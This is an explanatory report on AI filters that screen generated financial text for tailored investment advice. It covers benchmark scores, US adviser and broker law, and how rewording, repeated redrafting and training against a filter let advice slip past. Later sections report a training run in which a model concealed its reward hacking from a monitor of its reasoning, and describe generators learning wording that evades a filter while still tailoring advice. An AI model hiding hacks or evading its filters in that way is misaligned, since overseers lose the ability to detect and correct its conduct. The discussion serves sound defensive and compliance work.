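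For a publisher, the test's definition of advice is a bigger problem than the scores. Gehrmann and colleagues count any answer about whether to buy, sell or hold an investment as advice, along with rankings, price forecasts and credit ratings. That would include Seeking Alpha's stock grades and most of Lowe's newsletter. A filter with a perfect score on this test would therefore block most of what a lawful stock-tip service publishes.

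The Bloomberg team says each firm needs definitions that suit its own business, and it doesn't present its categories as a legal test. It notes that giving advice is less of a risk for firms whose core business is advising. An answer that counts as a violation at a data vendor may be part of the service an advisory firm sells.

### High scores on other financial rules

Researchers have since built filters specifically for financial regulation. *FinGuard* used language models to extract a list of violations from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents and to write questions and answers that break or comply with the rules. Three experts then labeled a test set of 1,020 question-and-answer pairs.

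The project reports F1 scores, which combine recall with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that really break the rules:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On answers, Llama Guard 3 scored 29 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 64, and the project's own small model scored 85. The small model is a version of Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba, that the project trained on a specific set of rules. Before that training, Qwen3-8B scored 23.

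F1 ignores how many lawful texts a filter correctly passes, so these scores are easy to misread. In the test set, 315 of the 1,020 answers break the rules. A filter that blocked every answer would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.31, giving an F1 score of 47, which is higher than Llama Guard 3's. Of the users' questions, 744 break the rules, so blocking every question would score 84, about ten points more than GPT-5.1 did.

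The project also tested whether its model could adapt to new rules. With ten policy documents from unfamiliar sources, the model's F1 score rose from 68 to 94 after further training without human labels. But all 100 test questions were violations, so false alarms were impossible and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100. The model's scores correspond to recall rising from 52 of the 100 questions to 88.

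The project's 11 main categories include money laundering, lending fraud and market manipulation, but not investment advice. Its results for questions suggest that clear procedural rules are easier for the model than rules that depend on intent and context. The model scored 96 on data security and 82 on corruption.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, tested 19 filters, including commercial products, on a wider range of policies. On finance, IBM's Granite Guardian had an F1 score of 90. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 64, catching 53% of the unsafe examples, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. The finance examples concern fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, so Granite Guardian's score doesn't show whether it can tell a newsletter from an adviser.

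### What vendors call investment advice

AWS illustrates its "Investment Advice" topic with two sample phrases, "Is investing in the stocks better than bonds?" and "Should I invest in gold?" A textbook writer could answer the first without knowing anything about the reader.

Turbot, which sells software for managing cloud settings, has a different sample for the same Amazon feature. Its entire definition is "Providing personalized investment advice." This is much closer to the legal category, but it doesn't specify what "personalized" means, so that is left to the filter.

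Here is how the definitions treat the newsletter's instruction to buy March wheat.

| Definition | Does the wheat message count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's sample | Yes | The subject |
| Gehrmann and colleagues' category | Yes | The subject and the kind of statement |
| Li and colleagues' policy | Yes | Whether the text gives direct guidance on investments |
| Turbot's sample | No | Whether the advice is personalized |
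| The CFTC's rule | No | Whether clients' circumstances determined the advice |

A Bedrock customer can write a definition that is closer to the law than AWS's sample: "Advice to buy, sell or hold an investment that is based on the reader's own holdings, income, debts, age or goals". This fits within the 200-character limit and needs no exceptions. A good filter using it would pass the wheat message and block the one about margin.

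The policy in the BlackRock tests also excludes information about a financial company's own products, services or strategies from investment advice, an exception that suits an asset manager. Yet in one sample conversation, the assistant ends by promoting "our high-yield bond products" to a user with little tolerance for risk, and Li and colleagues note that this may be a direct recommendation. The judge therefore still has to answer the hard question of when describing a product becomes recommending it.

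AWS suggests blocking "illegal investment advice", but whether a bank's advice is illegal often depends on the bank's licence, which neither sample definition mentions. As with the British rules, the customer's lawyers would have to decide whether the advice is legal before anyone wrote the definition.

### What a classifier learns from its labels

A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the distinction its labellers intended. Suppose a company trains one to recognise advice, using letters from its advisers and articles from its newsletter. The letters are friendly, address the reader as "you" and discuss retirement, while the articles are brisk, refer to "investors" and discuss companies. The classifier can get every training example right by relying on pronouns, tone or subject. It may then block a chatty newsletter article about retirement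 and let through a curt message from an adviser.

One remedy is to train classifiers on closely matched pairs. *FinGuard* pairs questions such as "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements", so that a model can't succeed just by recognising the subject. For tailored advice, a useful pair might be "Sell half your corn, because your margin is low" and "Sell half your corn if your margin is low". The first depends on a fact about one client, while the second could go to every subscriber. A classifier trained on thousands of such pairs would come much closer to learning the legal distinction.

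Someone still has to label the examples correctly, and hiring lawyers to do it is expensive. In the BlackRock tests, language models wrote the conversations and supplied the reference labels. Li and colleagues say future work could add labels from legal or compliance staff.

The conversations without advice in those tests are also unusually easy to classify. The instructions for generating them ruled out any recommendation, even an indirect one, and any reference to the user's own strategy or investments. The judge therefore only had to distinguish advice from plain education. The tests apparently contained no lawful stock tips, which a publisher most needs its filter to allow.

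*FinGuard*'s training labels came from a majority vote of several language models. On 50 examples labeled by people, this method had an F1 score above 95. The experts who labeled the test set at first agreed on 86.9% of cases. After discussion they revised 108 labels and removed 30 pairs on which they still disagreed. Removing those pairs made the benchmark cleaner but also easier, since a deployed filter has to classify disputed cases too.

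Labels can also encode a rule that has little to do with the law. Gehrmann and colleagues report that MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI safety benchmarks, treats specialized financial advice as acceptable if the model adds a disclaimer. A classifier trained on that rule would learn to detect disclaimers, but Westpac's calls were personal advice even though they began with a disclaimer.

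A filter that performs well on one set of labels may perform poorly on another, even when the category names are similar. Llama Guard 3 had a reported F1 score of 0.94 on its developers' own test, but it scored 0.34 on the Bloomberg category closest to what it was trained for, which covers violence, weapons and similar topics.

Court decisions are a more promising source of labels. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) used 65 court cases about people practicing law without a licence. In most US states, anyone may provide general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. The team turned each case into a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled out. They then used the judges' reasoning to write a rubric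 for each request that distinguishes legal advice from general information.

Researchers could do the same for investment advice, using the CFTC's eight examples and cases such as *Lowe*, *Park* and *Lingley*. These would make a good test but are too few to train a classifier. OpenAI reports that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still beat its policy-reading models. There are far fewer rulings than that on who is an investment adviser.

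### Judges that read the rule

A shortage of labels matters less to a judge, which can start from the legal test itself. Someone who favors judges could reasonably object that these studies did not give most of the filters a fair test, because the filters screened for violence and crime or used a definition that lawyers would not recognize.

The BlackRock tests offer some support for this view. Li and colleagues compared judges that had only written instructions with judges that also saw six labeled conversations. The advice was explicit by the end of some conversations, but in others it was only implied by several replies taken together. The table shows the share of advice the judges caught in five-turn and ten-turn conversations.

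| What the judge received | Explicit, short | Explicit, long | Implied, short | Implied, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Plus six random examples | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| Plus the six most similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

In long conversations with implied advice, giving the judges similar examples doubled the share of advice they caught, from 42% to 84%. An operator could get that benefit with a fairly small collection of labeled conversations and no training. But the examples came from the same generating process as the test, so some of the gain may come from matching patterns specific to that process. Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the judges may also have become more likely to label any conversation as advice.

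The judges were often confident about implied advice even when they were wrong. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss many of these errors. An autonomous generator has no person to review its texts, but its operator might instead hold back those on which the judge is unsure, which would miss the same errors.

Larger models are much better at this task. In *FinGuard*'s tests, the largest Alibaba model scored 64 on answers, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 23 with the same instructions. GPT-5.1 also scored 64, but it is now more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

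Developers can also train a model to follow unfamiliar policies. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a test of 543 conversations, each with its own written rules, such as a limit on the length of replies. Llama Guard 3 accepts custom categories but had an F1 score of only 13.1%. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on other policies, did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

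In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) took this further by training a model on cases where the same behavior breaks one policy and complies with another, which makes the model less likely to classify by topic alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test and 71.8% on Hoover and colleagues' test. An operator with an unusual policy should probably expect accuracy closer to the lower figure until it has run its own trial.

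OpenAI's larger policy-reading model got only 46.3% of texts right in an internal test, but the task would be easier for a publisher with one policy. The test applied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model was right about all of them. With five policies, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

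None of these studies tests whether a model given the CFTC's rule, the client's file and the message reaches the same verdict as a lawyer. A current model would probably classify most of the CFTC's eight examples correctly if given the facts, but the examples have been public since 2000, so the model may have seen them in training. A proper test would need new cases, including pairs with the same message but different client files.

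The legal-advice study's method would be hard to copy in a working filter. Escher and colleagues automatically classified 26,910 chatbot responses using a separate rubric they had written for each request, but a filter has to apply one policy to questions nobody has anticipated.

Breaking the legal test into separate questions may be more practical. Hoover and colleagues did this when labeling their training data. They had GPT-4o check each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. Three people then checked 743 of the harder examples. Their agreement with the labels was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

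To detect tailored advice, the operator could ask a model whether the text suggests a trade, whether it mentions a fact about the reader, and whether the suggestion depends on that fact. A capable model should answer all three questions quite reliably for the message about low margin. For "Reduce corn to two contracts", it would find a trade but no fact about the reader. The operator would also have to check whether the generator had access to the client's file, which can be done from an access log without a language model.

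## What happens when the advice is reworded or the generator adapts?

A filter that blocks a piece of advice in one wording may pass it in another. Suppose a generator reads in a client's file that the client has $15,000 and five corn contracts, and works out that the client should sell three of the contracts. It could word that advice in several ways.

| Form | Message to the client |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Your $15,000 can't support five corn contracts. Sell three today." |
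| Hypothetical | "If a trader had $15,000 and five corn contracts, selling three today would be wise." |
| Story | "One trader with $15,000 was holding five corn contracts. She sold three and slept soundly through the next fall in prices." |
| Ranked comparison | "Corn positions for a $15,000 account, best first: two contracts, three, five." |

All four lead this client to the same trade. For a functional category, a *paraphrase* is a rewording that leads the reader to do the same thing. Researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a sentence with roughly the same meaning, so they would not count a story about another trader as a paraphrase of an instruction. Most of their measurements therefore cover the milder part of the problem.

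Under the CFTC's rule, all four messages are tailored, because the client's file determined them. A test based on the reader's impression might treat them differently, because a ranked list is less of a call to action than "Sell three today". A broker's filter that blocks the instruction and passes the list is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Some rewordings keep the evidence of tailoring but put it in a form the filter doesn't recognize. For example, a hypothetical can still contain the client's exact balance and holdings, and a good judge with the client's file could notice the match. Other rewordings, such as "Two corn contracts is plenty for now", remove the evidence from the text, so a better text-only filter wouldn't help.

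### Near copies

Some of the earlier evidence concerns filters that look for exact matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied models that repeat passages from their training data. They built a filter that checks each token (a word or part of a word) before the model adds it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list of common sequences from the training data, the model has to pick a different token.

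The filter stopped all exact copying of the listed sequences and made the output less similar to the originals overall. But the models still sometimes produced near copies, with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", even though nobody had asked them to get around the filter. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot also produced near copies despite its own filter against copying public code.

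The models in that study are now old, but the same mechanism still affects word lists. When a filter blocks the most likely wording, the model produces the next most likely, which often means the same thing. A model that can't write "sell three contracts" may well write "cut your position to two".

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rewrite whole paragraphs and tested whether detectors could still identify the text as machine-written. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human writing, a detector called DetectGPT caught 70.3% of one language model's passages before rewriting and 4.6% afterwards.

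This is weaker evidence about advice filters than it looks. A thorough rewrite disturbs the statistical traces of machine writing that those detectors relied on, but it mostly preserves the meaning, which is what an advice filter is supposed to respond to.

The defense in the same paper is more useful here. The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes and compares any new text with it by meaning instead of wording. With 15 million stored texts, this method found 97.3% of the rewritten passages in one test and 80.4% in another, again flagging 1% of human writing. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a later finding that five rounds of rewriting could cut the accuracy of such methods by 75%, though it was unclear whether the texts kept their meaning.

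An operator could keep a library of blocked drafts and check whether each new draft matches any of them in meaning. That should catch a redraft that merely swaps "sell" for "close". It would also catch a lawful newsletter article that recommends the same trade, because the article can match a blocked draft in meaning even though only the draft was based on a client's file.

### How often rewording changes the verdict

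Researchers have since directly measured how filters handle rewording, though on harmful content and unsafe actions rather than investment advice. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open-source filters on replies from a language model. They had another model reword each reply, discarded rewordings that seemed to change the meaning, and counted how often at least one of the remaining versions reversed the filter's verdict. In one example, a filter scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98, where 1 is safe, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41.

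Rewording rarely caused false alarms but often got blocked text through. It reversed fewer than 1% of the filters' high-confidence "safe" verdicts, compared with 36% to 75% of their high-confidence "unsafe" verdicts.

The higher figures probably exaggerate the problem. Values such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that few replies were in the confidently unsafe group. A small model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some may have changed the meaning. One reversal is enough to count, so the figures rise with the number of attempts. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, at least one of 15 would reverse it 54% of the time.

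*Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a model to rewrite replies in different styles, then tested several safety judges on the results. Rewriting replies as stories made some judges pass more unsafe text, although it barely affected how people judged the same replies. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. A filter for investment advice could easily have the same weakness when the advice is written as a story about a trader.

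More recent results are better, at least for some models. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges by adding one of nine fixed texts before or after each otherwise unchanged reply. In the worst case, this reversed 19.9% of correct "unsafe" verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but only 0.4% of those by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's policy-reading safeguard model changed its verdicts no more often than when it judged the same text twice. A simple keyword filter did worst, since one added sentence made it call all 287 harmless refusals unsafe.

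The instructions mattered as much as the model. When the team told GPT-4o-mini to grade only the content and ignore tone and framing, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. But that instruction could cause errors with investment advice, because US brokerage rules make context and presentation part of the test. For example, a sentence saying that every customer received the same message may be relevant, if it is true.

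Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, provide the strongest evidence that current filters can be stable. They tested 19 filters that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Rewording the user's request in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change in spacing did. Translating it had a larger effect, up to 10.5 points for one specialized filter.

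However, the researchers reworded the request and kept the action the same, whereas an advice filter has to cope with changes in the text it is judging. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate filter in the test, gave the same verdicts with the original request as with no request at all, so it was stable because it wasn't using the request. An advice filter could become stable in the same way by ignoring the customer's question, but it would lose facts it needs, such as the customer's age and savings.

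A judge's verdict can also depend on how the operator words the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies without changing what they required, and three people confirmed that each version was equivalent. The rewrites reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation, and between 18% and 43% of the reversals were in clear cases. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive change was moving an exception to the front of the policy.

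That is a problem for a policy on investment advice, because the publisher's exclusion is an exception. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra reversals under equivalent rewrites, so an operator can reduce the problem by using a better judge. The operator can also test several wordings of the policy on the same labeled messages before choosing one.

### Training filters to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos also trained their six filters to score rewordings more consistently. For each group of rewordings, they scored each version, chose a single target score, and adjusted the filter to bring every score closer to it. The method needs no human labels.

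Using the average score as the target made the filters very consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores toward "safe". A filter that passes everything is consistent because it always gives the same result. The final method is more cautious. If a few rewordings score much safer than the rest, it sets the target near the scores of the less safe majority.

| Filter | Reversals before training | Reversals after | Accuracy after |
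|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 45% | 25% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 51% | 18% | 72% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 9% | 83% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28% | 15% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 30% | 16% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35% | 7% | 49% |

The reversal rates average the results for replies that the filter first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of human-labeled replies, and training changed them only slightly. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma was the most consistent of the six but was wrong about half the time.

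The results were mixed for styles left out of the filters' training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, reversals fell from 58% to 37% on replies it had confidently rated unsafe but rose from 6% to 10% on those it had confidently rated safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, reversals on safe-rated replies rose from 19% to 27%. Hypotheticals and stories about another investor differ from ordinary rewordings at least as much as legal jargon does, so an operator would have to include them in the training.

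This kind of training could also damage an advice filter. A rewording program could turn "Sell half your corn, because your margin is low" into "Sell half your corn if your margin is low" and treat the two as equivalent. The training would then teach the filter to ignore the legal difference between them. Someone who understands the rule should check at least a sample of the rewordings.

### Is filtering by meaning impossible in principle?

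Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering by meaning is *undecidable*, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their argument relies on language models' ability to write programs. An operator may want to block programs that do something harmful when run. Rice's theorem, a result about computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior falls into a forbidden class, unless the class contains all possible behaviors or none. A filter that has to handle every possible program therefore can't be perfect.

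Like the limit that Amer and colleagues proved, this theorem rules out a perfect general filter but not a useful one for short financial texts. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are limited. Undecidability requires an infinite set of cases. If a message can have up to 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^141 possible messages. Nobody could list them all, but the number is finite, so a table of correct answers exists in principle.

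The theorem also doesn't show how often a filter would fail. It applies equally to antivirus software, which still catches a lot of malware. Glukhov and colleagues reasonably cite malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too, but malware authors put effort into disguising their programs. A generator that writes daily notes on corn normally isn't designed to disguise its output.

The argument does bear on a publisher whose AI system writes trading software, like the program in *Vartuli*. A filter can't always determine what such software will recommend. To be cautious, it can block any program that reads the user's holdings, but that would also block some harmless programs, such as one that only displays the holdings in a chart.

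Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which does cover texts of limited length. Suppose an operator allows some texts and forbids others. Someone could devise a code that turns forbidden texts into allowed ones. If the model can apply the code and the reader can reverse it, the reader can recover the forbidden text. The paper assumes that a text is forbidden whenever its reader can decode it into a forbidden one. Since the operator doesn't know which codes the reader knows, any allowed text might count as forbidden, and the only consistent policies are to allow everything or nothing.

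The proof is valid, but it assumes that readers share a secret code with the generator. A newsletter's subscribers do not, so the operator can take "Corn prices rose on Tuesday" at face value.

A mild version of the problem occurs in ordinary conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells a client on Monday to sell three corn contracts if the price falls below $4.50, and on Thursday it writes, "It's time for the plan we discussed." Only that client can tell what the message means. A filter that checks only Thursday's text will probably pass it, but one that is also given Monday's conversation should easily catch it.

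The paper suggests getting around these limits by restricting outputs to a pre-approved set, though this makes the model less useful. That could work for British firms providing targeted support, since they already write their suggestions in advance, but not for a publisher that wants new commentary every morning.

### Redrafting until something passes

A generator can get around a filter without anyone trying to. When the filter blocks a draft, the system may generate new ones until one passes. Ippolito and colleagues call this "retroactive censoring". A product team probably sees it as ordinary error handling, since the customer would otherwise get no answer.

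If every draft contains tailored advice and each has an independent 2% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Drafts | Chance that tailored advice gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A filter that catches 98% of tailored drafts will still let at least one through on most requests if the system can try 50 times per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety testing, where generating many candidates lets a judge's errors accumulate, and calls the problem unexamined.

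In practice, some drafts will drop the advice, so the redrafting loop often ends with a lawful message. Suppose 1,000 clients each ask a question, and 90% of all drafts, including redrafts, are tailored. The filter misses 2% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. If the system discards blocked drafts, 18 tailored messages and 90 lawful ones get through. If it redrafts until something passes, all 1,000 clients get a message, and about 167 of the messages are tailored. One in six delivered messages is tailored in both cases, but redrafting produces more than nine times as many violations.

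The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the filter reliably detects a certain kind of advice, rewording it won't help. In the extreme case where 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, 50 drafts are no more likely to succeed than one. But if the generator receives the filter's reason for blocking each draft, later drafts may be more likely to get through than earlier ones. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each draft, the chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is 49% instead of 18%.

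Redrafting can defeat even a filter that never misses evidence in the text. Suppose the filter blocks every draft that mentions the client's circumstances, but one draft in ten recommends the same trade without mentioning them. Ten drafts then have a 65% chance of including at least one such message. It might read "Reduce corn to two contracts", which contains nothing the filter blocks. Because the filter rejects the drafts that show the advice was based on the client's circumstances, the released message is harder to classify than what the generator first wrote.

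The simplest defense is to limit the number of drafts. With a limit of three, the chance of a failure in the first example is 6%, and if the filter rejects all three, the system can send a standard reply or nothing. Operators should also count failures per request, because a filter's error rate per draft doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts.

Asking the same judge to check a text several times helps only a little. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the worst reversal rate fell from 19.9% to 18.2%. Adding a different judge is more promising, because the judges they tested had different weak spots. The addition that most often misled Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3% of its verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. If two filters each missed 2% of tailored drafts, and their misses were independent, the chance of at least one of 50 drafts getting past both would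 be about 2%. Real filters probably share some weaknesses, so the true figure would be higher.

### Training against the filter

An operator may also use the filter's verdicts to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model write many texts, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. If passing the filter raises the score, the model might learn to stop giving tailored advice, or it might learn to give the same advice in words that the filter accepts, since both raise the score equally.

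The usual measure of success, a drop in the share of drafts blocked, doesn't distinguish between a generator that gives less tailored advice and a filter that misses more of it. If the filter blocked 100 of every 1,000 drafts before training and blocks 20 afterwards, either change could explain the drop.

This can happen without any training. A team might rewrite the generator's instructions every week and keep whichever version the filter blocks least. After a year, the team will have selected for wording that the filter accepts, much as training would, perhaps without anyone noticing.

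A training run at Google offers an analogy. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on an answer. Google looked for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

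In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

That case differs from an output filter because the reasoning only described the hacks, so the model could stop mentioning them and still carry them out. With advice, the words are often part of what the law regulates. If training stops a broker's chatbot from urging customers to buy, the chatbot may really be making fewer recommendations.

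The analogy is closer under the CFTC's rule. In "Sell three corn contracts, given your low margin", the last four words show where the advice came from. Training the generator against a filter that flags such explanations may remove those words while the client's file still determines the trade. The text would then no longer show that the advice is tailored to the client.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the optimization is light. An operator might therefore reasonably train on a filter's verdicts for a short period, if it can check the result another way.

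Google could detect the problem because it measured hacking in the solutions separately from what the model wrote about it. An operator needs a similar measure that doesn't depend on the filter used in training. A second filter, not used in training, would show whether the generator had only learned the first one's weak spots. To find tailored advice that the text doesn't reveal, the operator could rerun requests with different client files before and after training. If the filter blocks far fewer drafts after training but the trades change with the client file as often as before, the generator has probably learned wording that passes the filter and is still giving tailored advice.

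## How many mistakes does the law allow?

Even a good filter will miss some tailored advice, so an operator needs to know how many misses the law allows. US financial law sets no single limit. Whether a company counts as an adviser depends on its pattern of conduct, while a broker can break the rules with one message. Other duties concern a firm's precautions more than its results.

### Rare and isolated advice

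The Investment Advisers Act covers only people "in the business" of advising, a phrase that SEC staff interpreted in 1987 in Release IA-1092, the SEC's *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants*. Advising doesn't have to be a person's main activity, but it has to happen with "some regularity". The staff treated frequency as a factor, though not a decisive one, and considered a person to be in the business if they did any of the following:

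- presented themselves as an investment adviser or as someone who provides investment advice;
- received a clearly definable charge for advice about securities, or earned money from transactions when clients followed the advice;
- gave specific investment advice in anything other than "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances".

Only the last of these conditions allows any mistakes. An app that advertises itself as "your personal investment adviser" meets the first condition no matter how well its filter works.

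The staff defined specific advice largely by its content. Recommending medical technology stocks counts as specific, and so does telling a client what percentages of their assets to put into high-yield bonds and mutual funds, but a general recommendation to divide assets among securities, life insurance and tangible assets does not. A classifier could learn that distinction. If a budgeting chatbot is meant never to discuss particular investments and its filter lets through a stock tip once or twice a year, its operator can reasonably argue that it isn't in the business of advising.

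A stock-tip newsletter can't use that argument, because it recommends securities in every issue. It needs the publisher's exclusion, which the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lowe* tied to communications that "remain entirely impersonal and do not develop into" fiduciary, person-to-person relationships. Read strictly, "entirely impersonal" rules out even one tailored reply. But "do not develop into" suggests a milder reading, since one mistaken reply to a stranger hardly creates a relationship of trust. The Court didn't have to choose between these readings, because the SEC hadn't shown any personal exchanges between Lowe and subscribers.

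The milder reading seems more plausible for a single accident, but a publisher would be unwise to rely on it. The National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025) warns that a publication "subtly offering tailored advice" risks being treated as an unregistered adviser. It doesn't mention any allowed number of lapses.

### One recommendation is enough

Brokers get no exemption for rare breaches of their best-interest duty. The duty applies "at the time the recommendation is made", according to the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, so each recommendation counts separately. The broker must disclose the material facts in writing before or when making the recommendation, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that particular customer's best interest.

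A recommendation that gets past a filter isn't automatically a violation. The rule requires "reasonable diligence, care, and skill", not perfect results, and the recommendation might suit the customer. But a broker that relied on a filter to block its chatbot's recommendations has probably not assessed whether any of them suit anyone, so it would have trouble showing a reasonable basis for them.

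The rule also prohibits recommending a series of transactions that is excessive when taken together, even if each one would be fine in isolation. A filter that checks messages one at a time could miss that violation.

### Reasonable precautions

Registered investment advisers must also have written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, under a rule the SEC adopted in 2003 in *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*. The SEC expects those policies to detect violations and correct them promptly as well, and advisers must review them every year. Having inadequate policies is itself a violation, even if no client has been harmed.

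An adviser could therefore break this rule by using a badly designed filter, even if the filter has not yet missed anything. The adviser could still comply if a well-designed filter missed some outputs, although each miss might break another rule. A registered adviser is allowed to give tailored advice, so its filter would target other content, such as misleading claims.

FINRA has applied a similar standard to the word lists that brokerage firms use to select employees' e-mails for review. In 2017, it fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million for a system that had let millions of e-mails escape meaningful review over nine years. The list wasn't reasonably designed to detect misconduct that the firm "knew or should have anticipated" would recur. The firm had mainly tried to reduce false alarms, and it hadn't periodically tested whether the list worked.

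The president of Wilson-Davis, a smaller firm, alternated weekly between reading 100 random e-mails and reading those flagged by a list of 24 terms. According to the 2019 settlement quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), most of the terms flagged too few messages, but at least one had the opposite problem and produced an unreasonable share of false alarms. Wilson-Davis paid $32,500. Neither firm admitted the findings.

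In the BrokeAndBroker post, Bill Singer complains that FINRA never says how many e-mails a firm has to read or what makes a list appropriate. A firm trying to set a threshold could fairly make the same complaint. FINRA's *Supervision of Electronic Communications* (2007) says that firms need not review every communication and leaves them to design a system that suits their business. But both firms had also failed to test their lists, which they could have done without knowing FINRA's preferred error rate.

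The 2007 guidance also recommends being able to exclude disclaimers from the search, because a standard line such as "firm does not guarantee" would flag every e-mail that contains it. An operator that adds a disclaimer to every message should likewise run its word list before adding it.

### A million messages

Suppose an autonomous generator writes 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are tailored advice. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. No filter in Bloomberg's tests did that well on financial advice.

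| | Tailored advice | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Released | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 32% of the blocked messages are tailored advice, because other messages are 99 times as common and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them. Checking the blocked messages by hand at two minutes each would take about 977 hours, with two-thirds of that time spent on lawful text.

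The 500 misses are about 0.05% of the released messages. If the million messages go out over a year, the system gives tailored advice more than once a day on average, which would be hard to call "isolated" or "non-periodic". The staff release doesn't specify whether to judge rarity by the share of messages or by their number, but its emphasis on regularity suggests that a large company can't excuse daily advice because it makes up a small share of its output.

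A broker must separately justify each of the 500 that amounts to a recommendation. Under the "reasonably designed" standard, the number matters less than whether the firm tested the filter, looked for misses and corrected them.

The number of misses depends as much on the generator as on the filter. Here is the same filter applied to generators that give tailored advice at different rates.

| Share of messages that are tailored | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocked messages that are tailored |
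|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 19,980 | 5% |

If the generator becomes ten times less likely to give tailored advice, the filter misses a tenth as many violations, but the number of false alarms barely changes. The system then breaks the rules much less often, but the filter looks worse to anyone reading the blocked messages, because 19 out of 20 are lawful.

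### One flaw, many readers

A strict rule that forbids even one violation is much harder to satisfy as the number of messages grows. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 5,000 messages is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

The chance of at least one violation passes one half after 693 messages. To keep it below 5% over all 5,000 messages, the operator would need a violation rate of about one in 97,000.

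Real errors are not independent, because the same generator and filter handle every message. A weakness that affects one reader will usually affect similar readers too. Ordinary software has the same problem. In one case FINRA (2026) reported, a coding error left the price off more than 11,000 trade confirmations that a firm sent to customers. The firm had no process for checking the confirmations.

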